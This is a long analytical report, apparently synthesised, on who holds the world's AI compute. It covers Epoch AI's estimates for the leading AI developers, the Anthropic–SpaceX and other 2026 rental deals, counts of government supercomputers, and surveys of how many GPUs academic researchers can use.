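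The main clue about the rest of the company is in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, which include $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research. This is about 90% of what OpenAI spent on research and development, and Google's own chips cost it less than OpenAI pays to rent chips. DeepMind could therefore have had as much compute for research as OpenAI. But Google has many other uses for AI chips, including an advertising business about as large as Meta's. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. Since the cloud business used half, this would leave only 10% for search, advertising and consumer products, so the estimate looks too high unless SemiAnalysis and Google measure compute differently.

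Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds. That would have given it between about 1.1 million H100e, slightly less than Anthropic, and about 2.3 million, well ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's narrow lead in the table is therefore uncertain.

The estimate for Meta Superintelligence Labs has the same structure. Epoch AI starts with a fleet of 2.31 million H100e and assumes that 74% of it is running and that the laboratory gets 52% of the running compute, or about 890,000 H100e. Most of the remaining chips run recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI calls its range for the laboratory's share, 33% to 80%, "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that category includes spending unrelated to AI. If 30% of all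 capital spending was unrelated to AI, recommender systems might have taken as little as 30% of the AI spending. Adding rented chips raises the median estimate to about 1 million H100e. Meta signed several large cloud deals late in 2025, and Epoch AI puts a 25% chance on none of that capacity running by December.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX, which went public in 2026, has described its data centres in some detail. Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus 2, both near Memphis, held about 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented capacity. The model run in Epoch AI's documentation gives a median of 635,000, slightly higher than the table's. That run includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's next phase was already running.

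### The conflict over Anthropic

For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts from the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to investors. It guesses that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. The average is 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% would only lower the median from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

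The power figure is a bigger problem. It implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent. If compute had been proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the lower end of Epoch AI's interval.

Epoch AI suggests several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, which would raise its power in December much more than its bill for all of 2025. Its chips may be cheaper, since Amazon and Google design many of them and Anthropic doesn't pay Nvidia's prices for those. They may also do less computation per watt, but this can't explain much, because adjusting for it only lowers Anthropic from 74% of OpenAI's power to 68% of OpenAI's compute. The power figure and the cloud bill may also count different things.

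Late growth and cheaper chips could together account for most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and OpenAI had 384,000. If both fleets grew exponentially from there during 2025, Anthropic would have paid about $1.40 per H100e-hour on average and OpenAI about $2.10 (calculated from the medians). A discount of one-third is plausible for a company that relies so heavily on Trainium chips and TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a comparable Blackwell chip.

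Evidence from Amazon's data centres also favours the higher figure. The Indiana campus accounts for 470,000 H100e, and a campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 probably served Anthropic too. If Anthropic had only 730,000 in total, that would leave only about 60,000 for the many Nvidia chips and TPUs it also rented.

Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI's memo to investors argued that Anthropic was "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve". OpenAI therefore had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but the cloud bill suggests that 1.4 gigawatts is too high.

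Epoch AI's figure of $6.8 billion for Anthropic's 2025 compute spending comes from press reports in December of that year about the company's projections. Anthropic's later share prospectus put the figure at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The later figure raises Anthropic's spending only from 42% to 45% of OpenAI's, so the discrepancy remains.

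### Deployment lag and the share of world compute

The share of the world's compute that these developers use depends on the deployment lag, the time between a chip's recorded sale and its first use in a data centre. A manufacturer records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, so the lag includes transit, storage and installation.

Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, and acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Technical faults can make the lag much longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many deployments of Nvidia's GB200 by months, even after cloud companies had received the hardware.

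Even a short lag between purchase and installation makes a large difference because sales are growing fast. Buyers had acquired about 12 million H100e by the end of June 2025, 16 million by the end of September and 20 million by the end of December. If every chip took one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year, compared with about 12 million if installation took two quarters.

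The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The shares below are simple arithmetic on medians, so they have no 90% intervals.

| Assumed lag | World total, end of 2025 | Five developers' share | OpenAI and Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all chips sold) | 20 million | 31% | 15% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 38% | 18% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 51% | 24% |

The 31% is too low as a share of running compute, because it compares the developers' running chips with a world total that includes chips not yet running. The 51% is probably too high, because a two-quarter lag would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, which would reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. At the low end of Epoch AI's ranges, with 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's running, the five developers would have had about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of the 12 million.

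Applying one lag to all chips is a simplification. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips take a year to install and the rest start running immediately. When sales are growing fast, many of the newest chips are then already running, so assuming a one-year lag for every chip would underestimate the total in operation.

Assuming a one-quarter lag, over 60% of running compute was outside the five laboratories. Epoch AI has not tried to break down the rest, but the likely users include smaller language model developers and companies that run models anyone can download. Recommender systems also use a large share, as do models for images, audio, biology and robotics.

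### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb the rest

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the two companies could take over most of this remaining compute within a few years. OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock had tripled in 2025. As an illustration, he supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and that both growth rates continue:

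*Share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t*

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the share held by all five developers grew that fast from 38%, it would reach 100% in about three and a half years.

There were good reasons to expect rapid growth to continue, at least for a while. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI also forecast internally that its capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that meant 12 gigawatts, its power would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and its compute would grow faster because newer chips do more computation per watt. The hyperscalers were raising capital spending by about 70% a year, enough in You's view to support two- to threefold annual growth in the world's compute.

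The projection is very sensitive to the gap between the two rates. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have 43% of the world's compute after five years, about half as much as in You's example. The evidence for fourfold growth comes mainly from one company over two years, which You says is not enough to establish a stable trend. Rivals such as DeepMind and Meta are competing for the same chips, and long contracts already commit much of the remaining capacity to other customers, so buying it could be slow and expensive.

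Even if the projection held, compute use could not keep growing at that rate indefinitely. Once the leading developers used most of the world's compute, their share could grow only as fast as the total supply. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. He doesn't expect AI progress to stop if spending levels off, because companies would keep adding chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models with the compute they had.

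Spending data from later in 2026 fit the first part of this argument. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. But these rates measure dollars, and the price of compute rose in 2026. You noted in May that renting a GPU for an hour cost about 30% more than earlier in the year.

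### The rental deals of 2026

Anthropic's May 2026 agreement with SpaceX is the clearest case of a developer taking over a competitor's compute. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (about 280,000 H100e), and the deal also covers part of Colossus 2. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

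The companies then expanded the arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are now worth up to $120.5 billion. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose this compute long before it has spent the full amount.

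Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, signed a smaller deal. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, of which about 1.1 million remained available to SpaceXAI after the Anthropic deal. Google's rental will reduce that further, although SpaceX is still adding chips.

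Google's deal with SpaceX shows why 2026 spending is a poor guide to compute. If the GPUs are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour. Long contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. An analyst who converted such spending at 2025 prices would therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of about three, though the SpaceX price may reflect a shorter commitment or additional services.

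The largest agreements differ in what the developer is renting and for how long:

| User | Supplier | Capacity | Stated cost | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broadcom (equipment leases) | TPUs | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs, including all of Colossus 1 | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Anthropic | Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
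| Anthropic | Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Google | SpaceX | 110,000 GPUs | $920 million a month | From October 2026 |

The Anthropic figures come from its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that the deals named there total $782–807 billion, but this mixes minimum payments, upper limits and estimates. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, of which Anthropic would owe about 80% even if it never used the capacity. The prospectus does not include Anthropic's capacity in gigawatts or its number of chips, so it cannot resolve the dispute over the 1.4 gigawatts.

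OpenAI has also continued to rent. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). In November it arranged to use 457 megawatts of AMD chips from TensorWave, a cloud company, over six years (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). The campus alone would provide more than five times the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but a lease of this size is weak evidence of how much compute will be running in any given year.

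Commitments on this scale raise the question of whether the developers can pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the $34.5 billion of debt behind Anthropic's first gigawatt of TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the loans from the lease payments. Broadcom guarantees part of the investors' losses on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. Separate loans of about $15.2 billion fund 1.43 gigawatts of data centres, with support from Google.

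Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Anthropic's case supports this, since lenders committed much of the money before its revenue surged in 2026. However, Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the TPU debt, so similar deals may depend on how much risk suppliers will accept. OpenAI also needs a great deal of outside money. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* describes a plan to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, with total spending exceeding revenue by $278 billion.

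Forecasts of how much capacity all this will provide by the end of 2026 vary widely. In its memo, OpenAI predicted 3 to 4 gigawatts for Anthropic, while other forecasts that You cites put both companies at 5 to 6 gigawatts each. At the 2025 average of 865 H100e per megawatt, 3 to 6 gigawatts would give Anthropic 2.6 to 5.2 million H100e, or more with newer chips. By the middle of the year, Epoch AI had identified much smaller additions of about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 and 200,000 at the Indiana campus. Added to the December 2025 median, these bring Anthropic to about 1.7 million H100e, not counting its share of Colossus 2 or any new capacity from Google and other suppliers.

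## Counts of known machines: what governments own

Sales data give only a loose upper bound on government holdings, because they group public buyers with neoclouds and ordinary businesses. A more direct method is to list individual machines and look up who owns each one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) does this for about 500 systems that started running between 2019 and early 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the listed systems' performance rose from 40% to 80%, and the public sector's share fell from about 60% to below 20%. The shift towards companies is almost certainly real, but even the 2025 public share is probably several times too high, because companies tend to announce fewer of their machines than governments do.

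### Building the list

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus that could support large-scale training. A system qualified if it had at least 1% of the peak performance of the world's leading system on the day it started running. This threshold rose from under 1,000 H100e before August 2024 to 2,000 H100e in March 2025. A cluster of a few hundred chips, which is large for many universities, would not be counted in the later years.

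The team searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows, and then country by country. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted the name and chip count of any machine mentioned on each page. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which people then checked by hand. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong.

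Other entries came from published records of AI training runs and from the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 lists accelerator cores instead of chips, so the team divided each machine's core count by the number of cores per chip.

The Top500 alone would be a poor guide to AI compute. It ranks machines by how fast they solve linear equations with 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores on that test, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers because Fugaku has no GPUs. Entry is also voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paid work to run a benchmark. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022.

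To calculate sector shares, Pilz and colleagues removed planned machines, doubtful reports and probable duplicates. This left 470 systems, including some from before 2019. They called a system private if a company owned it and public if a government body or university did. They called it public/private if it had owners from both sectors, or if it was a company project that got more than 25% of its funding from a government. Because the public share includes universities, it is an upper limit on what governments own within the list.

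### How companies overtook the public sector

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia GPUs. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer GPUs and over 50 times the performance. Performance had grown 2.7-fold a year for the leading company systems (90% interval 2.5 to 2.9) and 1.9-fold a year for the leading public ones (1.6 to 2.2).

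Totals across all listed machines show a similar gap. Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors worked, estimates that installed performance grew 2.7-fold a year in the private sector and 1.8-fold in the public sector. At that rate, the installed performance of governments and universities would still grow about 34-fold over six years.

Most of the difference comes from spending. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion. The most expensive government machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost $600 million each. Governments also tend to build a handful of machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens to train models and serve customers.

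El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's performance for about 9% of the price. The comparison is rough, because American national laboratories get large discounts and the figure for Colossus is an estimate that could be off by a factor of three. One trade publication implied that Oak Ridge paid close to half price for Summit's GPUs.

### Why the public share is probably too high

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The list is not a representative sample, because coverage varies widely by chip and company. It includes 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and 43% of the chips that Meta reported but none of Apple's. They believe it covers government systems "much better" than industry systems.

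The effect on the public share depends on how much better:

*True public share = listed public share × overall coverage ÷ coverage of public machines*

The listed public share in 2025 was about 15%. If the list contained every public machine and 10 to 20% of all compute, the true public share would be only 1.5 to 3%. If it contained half of the public machines, the true share would be 3 to 6%. The listed 15% is right only if the team was no better at finding government machines than company ones, which the authors themselves doubt. (The corrected shares are simple arithmetic, and nobody has measured how complete the public entries are.)

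The combined size of the listed machines also suggests that governments own a small share of AI compute. In March 2025, the listed machines in the United States, China and the European Union totaled about 1 million H100e. Companies owned around 85% of listed performance, counting each chip in the fastest format it supports, which leaves roughly 150,000 H100e in public and mixed ownership. That is about 2% of the roughly 6.7 million H100e that chip designers had sold by the end of 2024.

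Despite the uneven coverage, Pilz and colleagues consider the overall distribution "broadly representative". They note that the shift between sectors is large and appears throughout the dataset, and they checked their Chinese total against an outside estimate, which are good reasons to trust the trend. If the list had always been five times as likely to include a public machine as a private one, the shares for 2019 and 2025 would both be wrong, but the change in the ratio between the sectors would still be right. The private-to-public ratio rose from 2:3 to more than 5:1, roughly an eightfold increase. Changes in coverage could have produced a shift that large only if companies had become far more open about their machines.

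A check on China's total doesn't test the split between companies and governments. Better coverage of TPUs could only raise the private share, so the 15% is best treated as an upper limit for the public sector, and governments' own share must be lower still.

A later edition of the dataset doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI renamed it "GPU Clusters", since many of the machines do work unrelated to AI, and last updated it in March 2026. It has since deprecated the dataset and directs readers to its newer data-centre database. The coverage estimate still refers to March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) also gives a different entry rule for systems built after 2024, a fixed minimum of 1,000 H100e, so later entries aren't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

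### Newer counts of data centres and clusters

The replacement covers far more of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. By early December, Epoch AI's estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world's total installed compute is uncertain.

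Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for permits and other documents. AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centres have cooling equipment outside the building, and analysts can count the units and fans from above. They convert the count into electrical power for the computing equipment:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

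Seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. But Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1.5 gigawatts, was badly wrong because Epoch had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch now expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

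Estimating a site's compute from its power often depends on the ownership data from chip sales. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it assumes they are the types the owner had acquired about a quarter earlier. The resulting H100e figures are not fully independent of the sales estimates, although the buildings and the power are separate evidence.

All the owners that Epoch AI names in its June 2026 table of sites are companies. This is weaker evidence about governments than it seems, because the database would miss most government supercomputers even if it included every large company site. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that many data centres under 100 megawatts are missing. Frontier, a US government supercomputer, needs about 40 megawatts.

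By late 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100e. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, had just over 1 million. The next three, owned by Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, each had between 769,000 and 818,000.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) is closer in approach to the original list. Air Street Press, the publishing arm of a venture capital firm, compiled it with the search company Zeta Alpha. The index counts Nvidia data-centre GPUs by owner or operator and sorts them into deployed, installing and announced, using public disclosures up to 1 July 2026. Unlike Epoch AI's database, it includes national supercomputers.

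Its coverage is thin, though. Air Street counts 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs, less than 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China by October 2025, and it leaves out TPUs and Trainium chips. It can also be out of date. In July it still listed about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as being installed. Epoch AI had estimated that the site had 560,000 H100e by April, about twice what 110,000 Blackwell chips would provide.

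The index is more useful for government machines, since operators of national supercomputers usually publish exact chip counts. Air Street notes that these machines are "exact and visible" while private fleets are larger and harder to observe. Using the index to calculate the public sector's share would therefore repeat the problem with the 2025 list.

### The main government machines

Machines already running provide much less compute than governments' announced projects would provide. The table gives the last status that Pilz and colleagues or Air Street reported for each system, so some projects may have advanced since.

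| System | Host or sponsor | AI chips | H100e | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US Department of Energy | AMD chips | about 44,000 | Operating, March 2025 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US Department of Energy | about 38,000 | about 7,300 | Operating since 2022 |
| Solstice and Equinox | Argonne, US Department of Energy | 110,000 combined | about 280,000 | Announced or installing, July 2026 |
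| JUPITER | Germany, with EuroHPC | 23,536 | about 23,500 | Operating, July 2026 |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | fewer than JUPITER | under 23,500 | Operating, July 2026 |
| Sunway OceanLight | China | 108,000 processors | 3,000–6,000 | Operating by June 2021 |
| Fugaku | Japan | none | about 2,200 | Operating |

The H100e figures are simple conversions that depend heavily on the number format. Pilz and colleagues count Frontier as 14,566 H100 equivalents, based on 16-bit speeds. An H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, while Frontier's chips run no faster, so its count falls by about half in the 8-bit unit. El Capitan's newer chips also double their speed, so it keeps its full 22% of Colossus. The range for Sunway OceanLight reflects the same uncertainty about number format. Pilz and colleagues were also unsure whether to include it, because its processors mainly do the work of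 ordinary processors.

Argonne's Solstice and Equinox would add the most to the American total. At about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, they would together provide more than six times as much compute as El Capitan. That is about 19% of what Colossus 2 had in late 2026, and companies plan to open larger sites in 2027. Until the Argonne machines are running, the public sector is much further behind. El Capitan had 22% of the performance of the largest known company system in March 2025, and less than two years later it had 3%. At the leading systems' earlier growth rates, its share would have fallen to around 12%, so the gap has widened faster than before.

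In Europe, Air Street highlights JUPITER, Isambard-AI, Switzerland's Alps, Italy's Leonardo, Spain's MareNostrum 5 and France's Jean Zay. JUPITER is the largest, and six machines of its size would total about 141,000 H100e, so the six together have less than a tenth of the compute of Colossus 2. EuroHPC, the body through which the European Union and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, sponsors several of the six.

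The European Union has proposed five "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100e each, about four times the size of the current "AI factories", according to a policy brief by interface, a European think tank. A €20 billion fund would cover around one-third of the capital cost, which implies a total of about €60 billion, or €12 billion per site. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, this would buy well over 300,000 H100e of Blackwell chips per site, so either the minimum is very conservative or the budget allows for much higher costs. Because private investors would pay the other two-thirds, the gigafactories would fall into the public/private category that Pilz and colleagues use, rather than being purely government-owned.

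The largest national programme in Asia on Air Street's list is South Korea's, for 260,000 Blackwell GPUs. That would be about 660,000 H100e, more than all the machines in the table combined. Air Street counts it among projects that are announced or being installed, and a national programme may include chips that companies buy and keep. The biggest recent AI sites in China that Epoch AI describes belong to companies, so they don't add to the Chinese government's holdings. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100e, which is more than twice El Capitan's.

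### Who can use the public machines

Government-owned machines aren't reserved for government research. The Department of Energy designed Summit and its sister machine Sierra for many kinds of science. Such machines also run conventional simulations, so only part of the compute in the table is available for AI work. Owners don't report that share in a way that allows comparison across countries.

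Europe's AI factories have a more commercial purpose. According to interface, they are meant to give researchers, start-ups and other small companies the computing power to develop and test AI systems. Companies had already used public machines. Pilz and colleagues tried to match the 25 largest training runs of early 2025 to known systems, and succeeded for about half. They think the French company Mistral probably trained Mistral Large on Leonardo. It was the only run they linked to a named public machine.

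The British government paid for Isambard-AI and the University of Bristol hosts it, so it could be classed as either government or academic. Pilz and colleagues avoid the problem by counting both categories as public sector. Anyone who wants a figure for government alone has to decide case by case whether the funder or the host is the owner.

Governments can also rent compute, and anything a ministry uses on Microsoft's cloud is counted only in Microsoft's total, so the list of machines understates how much compute governments can use. The list also overstates their share of all existing compute.

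### Why sovereign AI is mostly not government compute

A careless count of government compute would be most wrong about sovereign AI. If the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, designers sold roughly 13 million that year, and Nvidia probably supplied about two-thirds of that. On those assumptions, sovereign AI's 15% of Nvidia's sales would be about 1.3 million H100e. This rough estimate is about 17 times the combined compute of El Capitan, Frontier and JUPITER.

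But most of these chips appear to belong to companies, as Epoch AI notes. A government can support a project with subsidies, land, power connections or a promise to buy services while a company owns the hardware.

Four companies hold the European and Asian clusters on Air Street's list. Deutsche Telekom runs 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in its Industrial AI Cloud in Munich, and Mistral has 13,800 in France. In South Korea, Naver's cloud business has 4,000 and SK Telecom has around 1,000. These machines may serve national goals, but ministries cannot simply assign the chips to public researchers as they could if they owned the machines.

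The distinction between government and company is harder to draw in the Gulf. HUMAIN, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched, plans to have up to 600,000 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly 1.5 million H100e. It is legally a company, but the Saudi state has much more influence over it than Germany has over a typical neocloud. Counting companies like HUMAIN as government owners would sharply increase the public sector's planned compute. It would increase operating compute much less, because Air Street lists the project among those that have only been announced or are still being installed.

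The country where chips are located is also a poor guide to who gets to use them. Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as the owner of the Stargate UAE site and OpenAI as its user. Epoch AI expected the first 250,000 H100e there by December 2026 and about 2 million by 2028. A host government may gain jobs, tax revenue and some bargaining power from such a project, while an American developer decides what most of the chips do.

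### Military and intelligence compute

None of these counts gives a separate figure for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Pilz and colleagues would count a known military machine as public, but agencies have strong reasons not to announce their machines, and a search based on news and voluntary rankings would miss an unannounced one. Such machines are the main exception to the rule that government machines are easier to find than company ones, so the corrected public share of 1.5 to 6% could be too low.

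The other methods only put an upper limit on hidden holdings. Nvidia records revenue from any chips it sells, so the world total should still include a secret American or European cluster, most likely among the "everyone else" owners. If an agency rents from a hyperscaler, the chips it uses are already counted in that company's holdings. Both cases would add little to the world total but would change who appears to be using the compute.

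Satellites could reveal a very large secret site, since it would need visible cooling and power equipment, but smaller sites would be easier to miss. Epoch AI says its coverage is weakest below 100 megawatts. A data centre of that size with Blackwell chips could hold about 121,000 H100e, nearly three times as much as El Capitan. Someone who noticed the building might still not learn who used it.

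China is especially opaque. The United States sanctioned several Chinese national supercomputing centres over concerns about military use, and Pilz and colleagues think this is probably why China now releases less information. They anonymised their Chinese entries to protect their sources, so outsiders cannot check which of the listed machines belong to the state.

Even a well-known machine can have a partly secret workload. El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons, so it is presumably used partly for weapons research. The figure of 44,000 H100e is a reasonable estimate of what the government owns there, but not of how much AI researchers could use.

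## Surveys and records: what academic researchers can use

Surveys of researchers, inventories of campus clusters and the hardware details in published papers are better evidence of what academics can use than lists of large machines, which leave out smaller campus clusters. Both surveys and papers suggest that a typical academic project runs on about four GPUs. Yet in 2022, American researchers who had to drop a project more often blamed a shortage of people or data than a shortage of compute.

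### What researchers named as their limits in 2022

That result comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States about how much compute they used and what held their projects back. Most responses came in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey received 410 complete responses, 67% from academics and 29% from industry, and 123 partial ones.

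Respondents rated talent well above compute. For their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge or skills had been very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire more people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because they lacked compute, though 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

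Academics differed little from industry researchers. They had spent less money on their most compute-intensive project but reported a similar number of GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour). An hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on the newest one, so academics may still have used much less compute. They were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about the next decade. According to CSET's summary, most did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry.

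These results are now mainly of historical interest, and even for 2022 they provide little evidence about frontier work. The team sampled from about 27,000 people who published papers between 2016 and 2021, plus about 3,900 people in industry, and fewer than 2% of that total responded. Employees of frontier developers who hadn't published at the chosen venues could enter the sample only through a LinkedIn job title or a list of 46 start-ups.

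The answer options were also too coarse to identify frontier projects. The highest category was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", which 57 GPUs would use in a year, so a laboratory with 60 GPUs and one with 60,000 could have given the same answer. Few respondents reported using that much. For one analysis, Gelles and colleagues merged the top category with the one below it, which started at the equivalent of about six GPUs running for a year.

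Heavy compute users were more worried about future access than light users, and the academics who used the most compute were the most worried. The team cautions that it surveyed too few heavy users and language model researchers to draw strong conclusions about them, and these are the academics whose work most resembles a frontier developer's.

### How many GPUs an academic can use

Surveys of hardware access give a bleaker picture. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024, about 60% of them PhD students. Respondents reported how many GPUs of each type they could use for one project, and for how long. Typically, they could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-supplied researchers could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s.

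How much compute four GPUs provide depends on the GPU model. Four A100s, the fastest chips respondents commonly used, equal about 1.3 H100e, while four RTX 3090s, gaming cards that many universities also use, equal less than 1.

Few academics could rent extra compute, because 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Buying was also much cheaper for anyone who could pay up front. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some waited two to three days for GPUs, and 41% could not run a job across several machines.

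Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to train known models from scratch with well-chosen settings. Four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training), in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, so the four-GPU run would need less than half as many GPU-days. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four chips 170 days, far longer than most respondents could keep them.

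The sample was small, and the team recruited people through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so researchers who were frustrated with their hardware may have been more likely to respond. But other surveys have found similar numbers. In Lee, Puerto and colleagues' *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text and speech, reported how many GPUs they could access. About 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had access to more than 100 each, and together they accounted for 86% of the 11,200 GPUs reported. Researchers at large companies had more than those in academia or at small companies. The total may be inflated, because colleagues who share a cluster could each have reported all of its chips.

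The typical number seems to have changed little since then. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, about 312 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama). Most projects used one to eight GPUs, most commonly one to four.

There is still little evidence about access. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still cited a 2024 survey for the figure of four GPUs.

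### Why both results can be true

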